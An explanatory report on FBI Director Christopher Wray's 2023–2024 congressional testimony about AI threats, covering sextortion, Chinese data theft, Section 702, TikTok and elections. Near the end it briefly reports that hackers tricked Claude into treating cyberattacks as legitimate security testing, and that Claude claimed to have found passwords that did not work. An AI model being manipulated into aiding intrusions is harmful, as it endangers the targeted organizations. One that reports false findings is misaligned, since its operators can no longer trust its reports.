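# Christopher Wray's Testimony to Congress on AI-Enabled Threats, 2023–2024

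## Where does AI appear in Wray's testimony?

Christopher Wray directed the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) from August 2017 to January 2025. The FBI investigates federal crimes in the United States and is the country's lead agency against foreign spies. Wray testified before committees of Congress at least thirteen times in 2023 and 2024, when generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or computer code on request) was reaching the general public. Very little of his written testimony concerns AI. Of six prepared statements from May 2023 to April 2024, four do not mention it, one mentions it in a single sentence, and one has a three-sentence passage on it.

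Donald Trump appointed Wray, who stayed on under Joe Biden. In Rev's *Senate Homeland Security Committee Hearing Part 1 Transcript* (2023), Senator Gary Peters introduces him as the FBI's eighth director, a former federal prosecutor in Georgia who had supervised the Enron task force. Wray's testimony carries weight partly because Peters put him under oath, and partly because the FBI director can draw on case files and intelligence that outsiders never see. The bureau leads the federal response to cyberattacks and the investigation of foreign malign influence, its term for covert, coercive or criminal efforts by foreign governments to sway American opinion, policy or elections.

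Congress also acts on Wray's testimony. It sets the FBI's budget, and in late 2023 it had to decide whether to renew Section 702, the part of US surveillance law that allows the government to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. His testimony also calls for some caution, because a director who needs money and legal powers from Congress has an incentive to stress the threats that support his requests.

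### Hearings and forms of testimony

Wray's appearances included worldwide threats hearings and budget hearings. At a yearly worldwide threats hearing, security chiefs describe the main dangers to the country. The intelligence committees and the homeland security committees each hold their own, so Wray could give much the same briefing several times a year. At a budget hearing, an appropriations subcommittee examines an agency's funding request for the coming fiscal year.

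Members of a judiciary committee may question the director on any part of the bureau's work at an oversight hearing, and in practice they pursue whatever divides them. The House Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2023) announced that the July 12, 2023 hearing would examine "the politicization of the nation's preeminent law enforcement agency". According to the committee's transcript, the chair, Jim Jordan, opened with social media censorship, Hunter Biden's laptop and Section 702. Jerrold Nadler, the senior Democrat, called the event "little more than performance art", and neither opening statement left much room for discussion of AI.

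Wray's appearance on January 31, 2024, fits none of these types. He testified to a House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, at a hearing solely about Chinese hacking.

Wray's testimony for any one hearing could take four forms: a prepared statement submitted in writing for the record, a spoken opening that is usually shorter and often different, answers to members' questions, and written replies to further questions that members may send after the hearing. The contents page of the House Homeland Security Committee's *Worldwide Threats to the Homeland* (2024), the official record of a November 2023 hearing, lists Wray's oral and prepared statements separately, with questions to him from three members in an appendix. Written replies can come late or never be printed. The House Judiciary Committee's volume for July 2023 contains questions to Wray from four members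 and a note that no response had arrived.

Wray's written and spoken texts for the April 11, 2024 hearing differ. *FBI director warns of 'elevated' public, national safety; pushes for increased funding* (Rumpf-Whitten, 2024) previewed an opening in which Wray would be "hard-pressed to think of a time" when so many threats were so elevated at once. The sixteen-page prepared statement does not contain that line. So the absence of AI from a prepared statement does not mean that Wray avoided the subject at the hearing.

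| Date | Committee | Kind of hearing | AI in Wray's testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 8, 2023 | Senate Intelligence | Worldwide threats | Open |
| April 27, 2023 | House Appropriations subcommittee | Budget | Open |
| May 10, 2023 | Senate Appropriations subcommittee | Budget | Absent from prepared statement |
| July 12, 2023 | House Judiciary | Oversight | Absent from prepared statement |
| October 31, 2023 | Senate Homeland Security | Worldwide threats | Absent from spoken opening |
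| November 15, 2023 | House Homeland Security | Worldwide threats | Absent from prepared statement |
| December 5, 2023 | Senate Judiciary | Oversight | Absent from prepared statement |
| January 31, 2024 | House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party | Single subject | Named once in prepared statement |
| March 11, 2024 | Senate Intelligence | Worldwide threats | Open |
| March 12, 2024 | House Intelligence | Worldwide threats | Open |
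| April 11, 2024 | House Appropriations subcommittee | Budget | One passage in prepared statement |
| June 4, 2024 | Senate Appropriations subcommittee | Budget | Open |
| July 24, 2024 | House Judiciary | Oversight | Open |

"Open" means this report has not established whether AI came up. Every other entry applies only to the text it names, so if an entry says "absent from prepared statement", Wray may still have mentioned AI in his spoken testimony.

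The intelligence committees' hearings need separate treatment because their main written text is an annual threat assessment that the intelligence agencies issue jointly. CyberScoop's *Intelligence officials warn pace of innovation in AI threatens US* (2024) quotes the 2024 edition's warning of "rampant deepfakes and misinformation" and of AI-generated computer viruses or new chemical weapons. Because the assessment is a collective statement, it is poor evidence of what Wray himself chose to emphasize.

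Wray did not testify at a public Senate threats hearing in autumn 2024. The Senate Homeland Security Committee had planned one for November, but he and Alejandro Mayorkas, the secretary of homeland security, declined to testify in open session.

### The same text from one hearing to the next

Wray's prepared statements reuse so much old text that the table should not be read as a record of his opinions. It does not establish that he had no concern about AI in 2023, slight concern in January 2024, and a little more in April.

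Two of Wray's written statements are nearly identical. He submitted *Worldwide Threats to the Homeland* (2023) to the House Homeland Security Committee on November 15 and *Oversight of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2023) to the Senate Judiciary Committee on December 5. Although one hearing was about threats and the other about oversight of the bureau, both statements are fourteen pages long, with the same headings in the same order and almost the same sentences. The chairmen's names differ, and the number of investigations into cartel leadership along the southern border rises from 78 to 79. Both statements give a figure of about 2,700 domestic terrorism investigations, but the first dates it to September and the second to November.

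Wray's November 15 testimony probably reused text drafted for his October 31 appearance at the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Threats to the Homeland* (2023) hearing. It dates the October 7 Hamas attack on Israel to "earlier this month", which was correct in October but wrong by November. The December version corrects this to "in early October".

Much of the stock text is older still. The earliest of the six statements, *Federal Bureau of Investigation Budget Request for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023), which Wray submitted on May 10, already contains the paragraphs on cybercrime, Chinese economic espionage, gangs and organized crime that reappear in July, November and December 2023 and in April 2024. Wray reported in May that "currently" at least 30 sites were openly offering child sexual abuse material (CSAM) on the darknet, which ordinary browsers cannot reach. The April 2024 statement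 repeats both the word and the number. In May 2023 he also described attacks on hospitals as coming while "America faces its most dire public health crisis in generations", a line evidently left over from the Covid-19 pandemic. He changed the verb to "has faced" in July, in *Federal Bureau of Investigation Oversight* (2023), and had dropped the clause by November.

One passage, repeated in all five of these general statements, bears directly on AI. In it, Wray argues that individual hackers have not become much more sophisticated but can now rent sophisticated capabilities more easily. This is a claim about lowering the barrier, meaning that a development lets people with less skill, money or time commit a harm that used to require more. People often make the same argument about AI, but here the cause is a market in criminal services paid for in cryptocurrency, and the argument was in place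 before anyone added AI to it. Elsewhere, the statements illustrate technological change with the internet, social media, encrypted messages and the darknet, or refer to "emerging technology" without naming any.

Wray's January 31 statement, *The CCP Cyber Threats to the American Homeland and National Security* (2024), is the exception. It covers one subject in only five pages, and most of it is new. It mentions AI once, as an example of an emerging technology, in a statistic about how much of the FBI's reporting came from Section 702. Wray uses the statistic to argue for the surveillance law.

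The general text was back by April 11. *Federal Bureau of Investigation Budget Request for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024) contains the only substantial passage on AI in the six statements. It concerns sextortion, which means threatening to release sexual images of a person to get money or more images. The passage was added to a paragraph from the 2023 statements, which keeps their figures for reports, victims and suicides.

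A reader can infer less from the absence of AI in reused testimony than in testimony written for the occasion. A paragraph from May 2023 that reappears in December shows mainly that nobody had a strong enough reason to rewrite it.

The drafters did revise the testimony when they thought something important had changed. They added sextortion between May and July 2023, the Israel-Hamas war that autumn, and in April 2024 a long passage on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that had taken over hundreds of routers. They never gave AI similar treatment. This is some evidence that, through 2023, the FBI did not rank AI as a threat that needed its own paragraph. It is much weaker evidence of Wray's own view. Omissions are also far weaker evidence than additions, which someone had to decide to make.

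Wray's spoken opening on October 31, 2023, is a better test because it was plainly written for the occasion. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI the day before, and Mayorkas, who spoke first, raised both deepfakes and the possible use of AI to develop biological weapons. Wray then spoke for about eight minutes, according to Rev's transcript, and did not mention AI. He spent most of the time on terrorism after the Hamas attack, then touched on cyberattacks, Chinese theft of technology and fentanyl before closing with a plea for Section 702. This omission looks more like a choice, but he was choosing what to put first three weeks after the attack, which hardly shows that he thought AI was unimportant.

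### What Wray said about AI outside Congress

The point is clearer in Wray's speeches. The four below are not testimony. Wray chose the theme, no legislator could ask follow-up questions, and the speeches are not part of any hearing record.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2023, before any of the hearings in the table, Wray said he was deeply concerned about China's AI program, which he described as unconstrained by the rule of law and built on stolen data and intellectual property. In July he warned a cyber summit in Atlanta that AI would make hackers more capable. His prepared statement for a House Judiciary hearing two weeks earlier contained nothing on AI. In September he told a conference run by the cybersecurity firm Mandiant that generative AI was making it easier for criminals and hostile states to produce deepfakes and malicious code. His long statements of November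 and December have sections on cybercrime and China but include none of these points.

The fourth speech, which Wray gave on February 29, 2024, at a national security conference in McLean, Virginia, allows the closest comparison. He said that AI and other advances had made election interference easier, as Tucker reported in *The U.S. is bracing for complex threats to 2024 elections* (2024). In Newsday's fuller version (2024), he predicted "more adversaries, moving at a faster pace, and enabled by new technology", and singled out generative AI.

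Six weeks later, in an election year, Wray submitted the April budget statement. It adds AI to the paragraph on sextortion, but its passage on foreign malign influence, the subject of the McLean remarks, attributes the changed nature of the threat to "the interconnectedness of the modern world, combined with the anonymity of the internet" rather than to AI. He had given Congress the same explanation, in nearly the same words, in May 2023.

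## What did Wray tell Congress about criminals using AI?

Wray's only written argument about criminals using AI was about sextortion. In *Statement of Christopher A. Wray*, Wray (2024) told a House appropriations subcommittee on April 11 that AI "has made this crime even easier to commit". Four months earlier, when a senator asked him about AI-made images of children, he discussed them briefly before turning to encryption.

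### The hardest step

In the older form of sextortion, an offender first had to get a sexual picture from the victim to use as a threat. Wray called this perhaps the most difficult part of the scheme. A wary teenager could end it by not replying. With AI, the offender makes a fake sexual image from an ordinary social media photo and threatens the victim with it, demanding money or real sexual images.

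Wray's claim that AI lowers the barrier is unusually exact because he named the step it removes. He did not mention that this makes parents' usual warnings less effective. In Rev's *FBI Director Wray Testifies Before Senate 12/05/23* (2023), the transcript of his Senate Judiciary Committee hearing, the chair, Dick Durbin, remarks that every knowledgeable parent warns children to be careful about what they send online and to whom. That warning works against an offender who needs the child's cooperation, but much less well against one using AI who needs only a team photo.

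Wray did not estimate how much easier AI makes sextortion. A victim can truthfully say that an image is fake, but that is little comfort to a fourteen-year-old who expects the whole school to believe it is real. Wray cited no prosecution involving synthetic content (images, audio, video or text made or altered by AI) and gave no count of such cases. However, the FBI had warned the public in June 2023 that more sextortion victims were reporting fake images made from their social media posts.

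Wray proposed modest remedies. The FBI would keep working with other police forces and with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the nonprofit that collects technology companies' reports of child abuse material, and would keep issuing alerts and helping victims. *Statement of Christopher A. Wray* (Wray, 2023) had listed the same remedies in November, in an earlier version of the paragraph that did not mention AI.

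### What the figures count

Wray's testimony cites over 13,000 reports, at least 12,600 victims and more than 20 suicides alongside its sentence on AI. These figures cover all financial sextortion reported to law enforcement, not just cases involving AI. Wray described the crime as coercing people "into sending explicit images online" and extorting money from them, which is the scheme that predates AI fakes. A case that began with a fabricated picture might not fit that description.

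Wray's testimony is also inconsistent about the dates. In November 2023 he said the figures covered 2022, but in April 2024 he said the same figures covered October 2021 to March 2023, which includes all of 2022 and six more months. Both versions could be true because each figure is a minimum, but they imply different rates. Thirteen thousand reports is about 1,080 a month over twelve months and about 720 a month over eighteen. The change of dates looks like a correction, though the April testimony does not acknowledge a mistake.

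Whichever dating is correct, the figures cannot measure the effect of AI. Even the longer period ended more than a year before Wray testified, and easy-to-use image generators reached the general public only in the second half of 2022. Sextortion was already growing fast by then. Senator Jon Ossoff told Wray in December 2023 that the FBI's Atlanta office had reported a 700% increase since 2021. Wray did not mention AI in his reply. He said the crime had suddenly become prominent over roughly the previous year and a half, and described a Michigan case in which a teenage boy killed himself after extortionists, learning that he could not pay, urged him to do it. The FBI worked with Nigerian police to arrest the suspects and bring them to the United States for trial.

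Later counts make Wray's concern hard to dismiss as speculative, but they do not establish that AI was driving sextortion. NCMEC counted about 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, about 67,000 in 2024 and more than 400,000 in the first half of 2025. The last jump is misleading because a large share of it came from Amazon, which had scanned data gathered for training AI models and reported what it found. The category also includes any link to generative AI, so it does not show how many reports involved sextortion or how many offenders would have failed without a fake image.

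### Durbin's question and Wray's answer

At the December hearing, Durbin asked Wray about AI-made child sexual abuse material. Durbin cited a letter from the National Association of Attorneys General urging Congress to study how offenders use AI to exploit children. As Durbin described the letter, offenders can generate new images of children or overlay photos of children who have never been abused on photos of children who have. He then asked what the FBI was doing to disrupt technologies used to exploit children and what obstacles it faced.

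Wray began by saying that the FBI had arrested about 3,000 child predators and rescued about 2,000 children in the previous year, though he did not link any of these cases to AI. He agreed that advances in technology made the threat "even more pernicious", and gave AI and synthetic content as examples.

Wray did not mention AI when he described the obstacles the FBI faced. He said one of the FBI's biggest concerns was that technology companies were moving toward "warrant-proof encryption", which scrambles messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them. The company then has nothing legible to hand over, even when a judge orders it to. Wray wanted companies to design their encryption so that they could still answer a warrant.

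Durbin asked why the companies resisted. Wray would not speak for their motives but acknowledged a long-running debate about privacy and security. Durbin then pressed him on what the privacy concern was where children were involved, and Wray replied, "You got me."

*Keys Under Doormats*, a 2015 paper by Harold Abelson and fourteen other computer security specialists, argued that giving law enforcement guaranteed access would make everyone's communications less safe. Someone would have to hold the keys, and anyone who stole or misused them could read the messages of innocent people, including children. Building in access would also make systems more complicated, leaving more flaws for intruders to find. The FBI gave this concern some support in November 2024, when it reported that Chinese state hackers inside US telephone companies had copied information subject to court-ordered law enforcement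 requests. Defenders of encryption add that investigators can still use account records, payment trails, seized devices and reports from users, none of which requires a company to read everyone's messages.

Wray told Durbin that some companies had historically sent law enforcement millions of tips about child exploitation, and that if those tips disappear, "the kids are still out there getting abused". Victims' own reports cannot replace those tips. Wray later told Ossoff that many children caught in sextortion feel trapped and do not know they have a choice.

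But this argument supports a different kind of access from the one he requested. A warrant lets police open the account of a person they already suspect, while the tips depend on companies being able to examine material across a whole service before anyone is a suspect. A company could build encryption that opened only for a warrant, which would fully satisfy Wray's request, and still lose most of the tips.

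### Would access to messages help with synthetic images?

The power to read encrypted messages would help with part of the problem. It would not stop an offender from making a synthetic image on a private computer, because that requires no messages. In sextortion, the victim receives the threat and can show it to the police even if the app encrypts it. Investigators then need the sender's identity and location, which the text of the messages may not reveal.

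Access to encrypted content would matter most where offenders trade images among themselves, since nobody in the group has a reason to report the others. In his April 2024 statement, Wray added a passage about this harm, describing encrypted apps on which offenders form groups to exchange CSAM and advice on exploiting children, "all with no fear of detection". In the November version, he had blamed only darknet sites. The new passage comes directly before the paragraph on sextortion and AI, but Wray drew no connection between them.

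Synthetic images also weaken the tips. Companies find much of the CSAM on their services by comparing files with digital fingerprints of images that investigators have already identified, and a newly generated image has no fingerprint on the list. Companies can also run software that assesses unfamiliar images, but it makes more mistakes. They face this difficulty even on services without encryption.

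Wray gave much the same answer to two other senators at that hearing, which is another reason to doubt that his answer to Durbin was really about AI. Encryption was a standing grievance that he raised on several subjects, including AI-made CSAM. When Amy Klobuchar asked what would help the FBI against sextortion, he referred back to what he had told Durbin about encryption. When Mazie Hirono asked how technology companies could help root out domestic extremists, he replied that extremists tend to move to encrypted platforms once they start discussing actual violence, and that companies needed to work with the FBI on that.

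### Skill for rent

Wray's older point that hackers "can now more easily rent sophisticated capabilities" is similar to his point about sextortion. His example in November, which he repeated in April, was Genesis Market, a criminal website that offered data stolen from over 1.5 million computers, including more than 80 million account credentials. Customers did not need to know how to break into a computer, because they could search the stolen data through what he called a user-friendly database.

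A Genesis Market customer does not have to steal login credentials, much as a sextortionist with an image generator does not have to persuade a victim to send images. If a market in criminal services was already reducing the skill needed for an attack, then a rise in attacks by amateurs is not by itself evidence that AI caused it. Wray's testimony offers no way to separate the two causes.

The two cases differ in what police can do about them. Police can target a market's operators, web addresses and customers. Against Genesis Market, investigators from 22 international agencies and 44 FBI field offices worked together, authorities seized 11 domain names under a warrant, and the US Treasury imposed sanctions. An image generator running on an offender's own computer gives police no comparable target. Wray did not make this comparison in his statements, but it is probably the best reason to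 treat the sextortion passage as more than the old argument applied to a new technology.

### Questions about fraud, hacking and terrorism

Senators gave Wray few chances to say more. Of the eighteen who questioned him on December 5, only Durbin and Cory Booker raised AI. Booker, who was interested in police use of AI, asked when the government would release guidance on technologies such as facial recognition and predictive algorithms. He said the guidance was past its deadline. Wray had not known of a missed deadline and promised to get back to him.

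Nobody at that hearing asked about AI in fraud, hacking or terrorism, and Wray did not bring it up. Cyberattacks came up repeatedly, mostly because he was urging Congress to renew Section 702. His written testimony that autumn listed online bank fraud and identity theft among organized crime's activities but did not connect either to AI.

The closest discussion of terrorists using AI came at the Senate Homeland Security Committee hearing on October 31. According to Rev's *Senate Homeland Security Committee Hearing Part 2 Transcript*, the chair, Gary Peters, raised the possibility that AI could help people create biological weapons in the last question of the day, which was mainly about poorly secured laboratories abroad. He asked Christine Abizaid, the director of the National Counterterrorism Center, which analyzes intelligence on international terrorism. Abizaid answered that most of the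 biological threat required more sophistication than the terrorists her center follows immediately had. She said AI could change that over time, especially with the next generation of models, and that it was important to have protections to keep the most dangerous information from bad actors.

Peters could reasonably have asked Wray as well. Wray's November statement called countering terrorism with weapons of mass destruction a "no-fail" mission for the FBI, and earlier in the same round Senator Rand Paul had questioned him at length about research that makes viruses more dangerous. But AI had little place in Wray's written account of terrorism. The attackers who worried him most were individuals or small cells using easily accessible weapons, for whom the barrier to an attack was already low. He did write that adversaries spread instructions for homemade bombs, but the means he named were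 the internet and social media.

Richard Blumenthal came closest to asking Wray about AI at that hearing. According to Rev, he ran out of time and told the witnesses that he would submit a question about it in writing, adding that their agencies had "a critical role to play". Earlier that day, Peters had complained that the FBI still had not answered the committee's written questions from the previous year's threats hearing. Wray replied that the White House budget office had to clear such answers, and promised to speed up whatever was within his power.

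## What did Wray tell Congress about foreign states using AI?

Wray told Congress that China could use AI to exploit the data it steals from Americans, and that it was trying to steal American AI to make its hackers more effective. He made both points in answers to questions. At the January 31, 2024, hearing on Chinese hacking, he did not mention AI in his spoken opening but brought it up in three answers.

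The transcript of that hearing is the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *The CCP Cyber Threat to the American Homeland and National Security* (2024). Senators also questioned him on AI, TikTok or elections at two worldwide threats hearings, in March 2023 and March 2024. The transcripts are the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2024) and *Open Hearing* (2025), respectively.

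| Hearing | Questioner | Subject | Did Wray mention AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 8, 2023 | Mark Warner | Technology as a national security issue | No |
| March 8, 2023 | Marco Rubio | TikTok's data, software and videos | No |
| March 8, 2023 | Michael Bennet | TikTok's danger to ordinary users | Yes |
| January 31, 2024 | Mike Gallagher | TikTok | Yes |
| January 31, 2024 | Raja Krishnamoorthi | TikTok's ownership; Chinese election interference | No |
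| January 31, 2024 | Dan Newhouse | Deepfakes and elections | Yes |
| January 31, 2024 | Seth Moulton | Using TikTok to favor a candidate | No |
| January 31, 2024 | Carlos Gimenez | TikTok's data and the AI race | Yes |
| March 11, 2024 | Marco Rubio | TikTok's algorithm | No |
| March 11, 2024 | Angus King | TikTok's ownership | No |
| March 11, 2024 | Kirsten Gillibrand | Generative AI aimed at voters | Yes |
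| March 11, 2024 | Mike Rounds | AI and biological weapons | Yes |

### Stolen data and stolen AI

Wray told the select committee that Chinese hackers were stealing American innovation and personal and corporate data every day. He said China also recruited insiders at American businesses and hid its role in joint ventures and investments. In this account, AI is primarily a way for China to use the innovation and data it has already stolen.

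Bennet asked in March 2023 what a "big data operation" would mean to an average citizen. Wray described the Chinese government "gobbling up" data and then using AI and supercomputing to choose targets for espionage and intellectual property theft. This is plausible, because software could search the records of 150 million people, far more than analysts could read, for targets such as an engineer with a security clearance and heavy debts.

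The figure of 150 million comes from the Equifax breach, which Wray cited to Gimenez in January 2024. In 2020, the United States charged four Chinese military officers over the theft from Equifax, a credit-reporting company. The case is good evidence that China can obtain such data, but not of what China did with it afterward. Wray gave no example of Chinese intelligence using AI to pick a target from stolen records.

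Gimenez argued that China needed text in Western languages to win the "race to AI", and that TikTok supplied it. Wray replied that China could feed Americans' data into its "AI engine", a phrase that could mean training a model or using one to analyze particular people. Credit records would help with analyzing people but would be nearly useless for teaching a model to write English. China also hardly needs TikTok for English text, since so much is freely available online.

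Wray's other concern was theft of AI itself. In March 2024 Rounds asked about China and Russia using AI to develop biological weapons. Wray left the military side to his colleagues and turned to protecting American AI from Chinese theft. If China stole American AI to power its hacking program, he said, "force multiplier" would "sound like an understatement". The stolen AI would help its hackers steal even better AI. He also thought the technology was worth protecting for defensive use, since good AI helps detect deepfakes.

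A criminal case already supported Wray's testimony. Five days before that hearing, the Justice Department announced charges against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer accused of taking AI trade secrets while secretly working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026. The following month, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them.

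Neither case involved the kind of hacking Wray described to Rounds. Ding was an employee who copied files, and the three companies allegedly abused a service open to customers. Anthropic accused the companies, not the Chinese state. Ding's case better fits Wray's broader account of Chinese theft. In January, Wray had told John Moolenaar about a recruited insider at a GE Aviation joint venture who helped Chinese intelligence officers hack GE.

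In a May 6, 2024 letter, the House Oversight Committee also expressed concern about China's pursuit of AI, but the letter adds nothing to Wray's testimony.

### "At least 50 to one"

Wray told the select committee that China had a bigger hacking program than every major nation combined. He did not say whether he was comparing staff, money or attacks. He also argued against cutting the FBI's budget, saying that even if all the bureau's cyber agents and intelligence analysts worked only on China, Chinese hackers would still outnumber them by at least 50 to one.

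Wray wrote in his prepared statement for that hearing that the FBI had "over 1,000 cyber personnel". At a ratio of 50 Chinese hackers to each of them, there would be at least 50,000 hackers.

That number is only a rough guide. The ratio covers agents and intelligence analysts, while "cyber personnel" may also include computer scientists and other staff. If agents and analysts made up 700 of the 1,000, the same ratio would imply 35,000 hackers. The FBI published no method and did not say who counts as a hacker. When Gallagher asked about the ratio, Wray said he put it at "at least" 50 to one partly because the Chinese government also works with cybercriminals. This suggests that the 50 does not include those criminals, but he did not say so outright.

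The comparison is also lopsided because it sets a whole country's hackers against one American agency's staff. General Paul Nakasone, who led the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command, pointed out at the same hearing that the United States outnumbers China once private companies are included. He called China a "near-peer" in cyberspace and expected the United States to stay ahead.

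The ratio is not about AI, and Wray did not claim that AI had enlarged China's hacking force or that the FBI could use AI to make up the difference.

### The 93 percent figure and Section 702

Wray also cited AI when he argued for renewing Section 702. He wrote that in the last half of 2023, 93 percent of the FBI's reporting on emerging technologies, "such as artificial intelligence", came from Section 702 collection. For raw technical reporting on malicious hackers, the share was 97 percent.

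The 93 percent figure measures how heavily the FBI relied on one source. It does not show how many reports there were, how many were about AI, whether they were accurate, whether anyone acted on them, or whether the FBI could have learned the same things by other means.

The figure was still useful to Wray because it tied Section 702 to a newer worry that both parties shared. Congress had passed the law mainly to track terrorists abroad, as Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, told senators in March 2023. In January 2024, Wray told Darin LaHood that Section 702 was the FBI's greatest tool against Chinese hacking groups. The year before, he said, it had revealed Chinese state hackers starting to break into an American transportation hub, and the FBI had warned the operator in time to remove them.

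But the law's critics in Congress objected mainly to how the government handles Americans' messages, and few wanted to stop it from spying on foreign hackers. When the government collects a foreigner's communications, it also gets any messages exchanged with Americans, and the FBI can later search the collection using an American's name or email address. The critics wanted a judge to approve such searches. Their proposals would not have required a warrant for a report on Chinese AI drawn from the messages of engineers in China. The 93 percent figure therefore supports renewing Section 702 but does little to support the case against adding a warrant requirement.

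The FBI's record gave the critics reason for concern. A surveillance court opinion released in May 2023 described improper searches for information about suspects in the January 6 attack on the Capitol, racial justice protesters and donors to a congressional campaign. Wray called the bureau's failures "wholly unacceptable". He said his reforms were working, and that the court had since found 98 percent compliance and the Justice Department 99 percent.

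In March 2024, Senator Ron Wyden put a narrower proposal to Wray, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. The FBI could still search without a warrant to see whom an American was communicating with, but it would need one to read the messages, with exceptions for emergencies, consent and cyberattacks. Wyden said the FBI's own data showed that it read content in less than two percent of its searches for Americans.

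Wray accepted that the percentage was small but said the number was significant. The government later reported about 57,000 FBI searches for Americans in the year to November 2023, and two percent of that is about 1,100. His main objection was that a warrant requires probable cause, in this case evidence linking the American to a foreign power, and that the FBI often gets this evidence from the content of the messages. He had already told Warner that a warrant requirement would slow urgent work. He also said that many searches were meant to protect victims, and that the FBI could never get a warrant for those.

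The point about victims is a good argument against a blanket warrant requirement, but a much weaker one against Wyden's version, which made exceptions for cyberattacks and for people who consented. The disagreement over probable cause is more fundamental. Wray wanted the FBI to read the messages to find out whether it had grounds for suspicion, but a warrant is meant to make investigators show their grounds before they read.

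The House rejected a warrant amendment on a 212–212 tie in April 2024. President Biden then signed a two-year renewal that tightened the rules for FBI searches but did not impose a general warrant requirement. The renewal ran until April 2026, so Congress had to take up the question again after Wray had left the FBI.

### TikTok

Wray was concerned that TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, was "beholden" to the Chinese government. He told Gallagher that this could give Beijing control over the data of millions of users, the algorithm that chooses their videos, and software on their phones. He said AI "enhances all of that" because China could feed Americans' data into influence operations.

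In March 2024, Rubio argued that TikTok's algorithm is itself AI and works only if ByteDance has access to users' data, so storing the data in the United States would not solve the problem. He asked whether ByteDance would have to comply if the Communist Party wanted the data, or wanted videos that would help or hurt a candidate. Wray replied each time, "That's my understanding." He had said much the same to Moulton in January. These answers concern what Chinese law would allow, and Wray did not testify that China had used TikTok in this way.

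Wray said that it would be extremely difficult to detect China secretly manipulating TikTok's feed. The absence of known cases is therefore less reassuring, and his warning is hard to test, because a manipulated feed might look the same as any other.

King asked whether the problem would largely go away if an American, Belgian or British company owned TikTok, and Wray agreed. When Gimenez asked whether he would ban the app, Wray said the decision was not his, but he did not see how to deal with the risks while China could control the business. In April 2024, Congress passed a law to ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. A new company owned mostly by American and other non-Chinese investors took over the US business in January 2026, and ByteDance kept a stake of just under a fifth.

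### Elections

Wray described AI as adding to an existing threat to elections. When Newhouse asked about deepfakes in January 2024, he answered that AI would "enhance some of the same information warfare" that foreign adversaries had long used. His example, which did not involve AI, was a 2020 operation in which Iranian hackers carried out a limited intrusion and then spread disinformation to exaggerate its success. Wray said that American agencies had exposed and largely defeated the operation, but that he expected more like it.

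Krishnamoorthi mentioned that China's foreign minister had promised not to interfere in the 2024 election. Wray said he would believe it when he saw it, but did not bring up AI. Later in the hearing, after her time had run out, Shontel Brown asked the panel whether there was evidence of China using AI to interfere. Wray did not answer. Jen Easterly, who led the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, deferred to her intelligence colleagues on that question and said the country should expect foreign interference.

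Six weeks later, Gillibrand similarly asked whether any of the witnesses had seen foreign adversaries intending to deceive American voters with generative AI. Wray first said he had to think about what he could say. He then said that all the most significant adversaries were taking "a hard look" at AI and that the FBI had seen it used in various settings. As for its use against voters, he was not sure he "could say that". He may have meant that he had no such evidence, or that he could not discuss it in public. Either way, he was more guarded than in his speech in McLean eleven days earlier.

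The other witnesses were more specific. Haines cited a deepfake from March 2022 in which Ukraine's president appeared to tell Ukrainians to lay down their arms. William Burns, the CIA director, said that al-Qaeda's branch in the Arabian Peninsula had used AI to make videos meant to inspire attacks. Brett Holmgren, the State Department's intelligence chief, told Gillibrand that generative AI would lower the barrier to election interference for groups with few resources.

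At the January hearing, Easterly too answered a question that might have gone to Wray. Ritchie Torres asked about AI that could let anyone attack critical infrastructure, and Easterly called for guardrails and regulation. She said that AI and China were the two great issues of the generation.

### What companies and governments found later

Later evidence mostly supported Wray's caution about elections. US intelligence officials said in September 2024 that AI was helping Russia and Iran produce election propaganda faster but had not transformed their operations. In 2025 OpenAI reported banning accounts linked to several covert influence campaigns, some of them probably Chinese, that had used ChatGPT to write posts and comments. Most of the campaigns drew little engagement from real people. But companies can report only the campaigns they catch, and engagement is a poor guide to whether anyone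 changed their mind.

The evidence on hacking changed more quickly. In January 2025, Google reported that state-backed hackers, including Chinese and Iranian groups, were using its Gemini model to do research, fix code and translate. Gemini made them more productive, but Google did not find that it gave them new abilities.

Ten months later, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The hackers got into only a few of the targets, and Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work.

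This is close to what Wray had warned Rounds about, except that the hackers used Anthropic's own service and did not need to steal an American model. They tricked Claude into treating the attacks as legitimate security testing. Wray's 50-to-one ratio also looks dated after this case, because a few people directing AI can now do work that used to take a much larger team.

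## Did the FBI ask Congress for money to deal with AI?

The FBI did not label any increase in its budget requests for fiscal 2024 and 2025 as money for AI. Each year, it asked for hundreds of positions to deal with hacking, spying and other threats. Some of the people hired would probably have worked on cases involving AI, but Wray did not say how many.

Most of each request, about $11 billion, was to continue existing work. Program enhancements, which pay for new or expanded work, made up less than two percent. The table compares the 2024 enhancements, from Wray's May 2023 statement, with those in the FBI's *FY 2025 President's Budget Request* (2024).

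| Purpose | Fiscal 2024 request | Fiscal 2025 request |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber investigations | $63.4 million, 192 positions | $7.0 million, 12 positions |
| Protecting the FBI's own networks | $27.2 million, 4 positions | No separate increase |
| Counterintelligence | $4.5 million, 30 positions | $17.8 million, 44 positions |
| Counterterrorism | $13.0 million, 43 positions | No separate increase |
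| Crimes against children and human trafficking | $6.4 million, 17 positions | No separate increase |
| Gun background checks | $8.4 million, 27 positions | $8.4 million, 27 positions |
| DNA processing | $53.1 million, 7 positions | No separate increase |
| Secure communications, body cameras and electric vehicles | $20.0 million | No separate increase |
| Restoring positions lost since 2023 | None | $85.4 million, 270 positions |
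| All enhancements | $196.0 million | $118.6 million, 353 positions |

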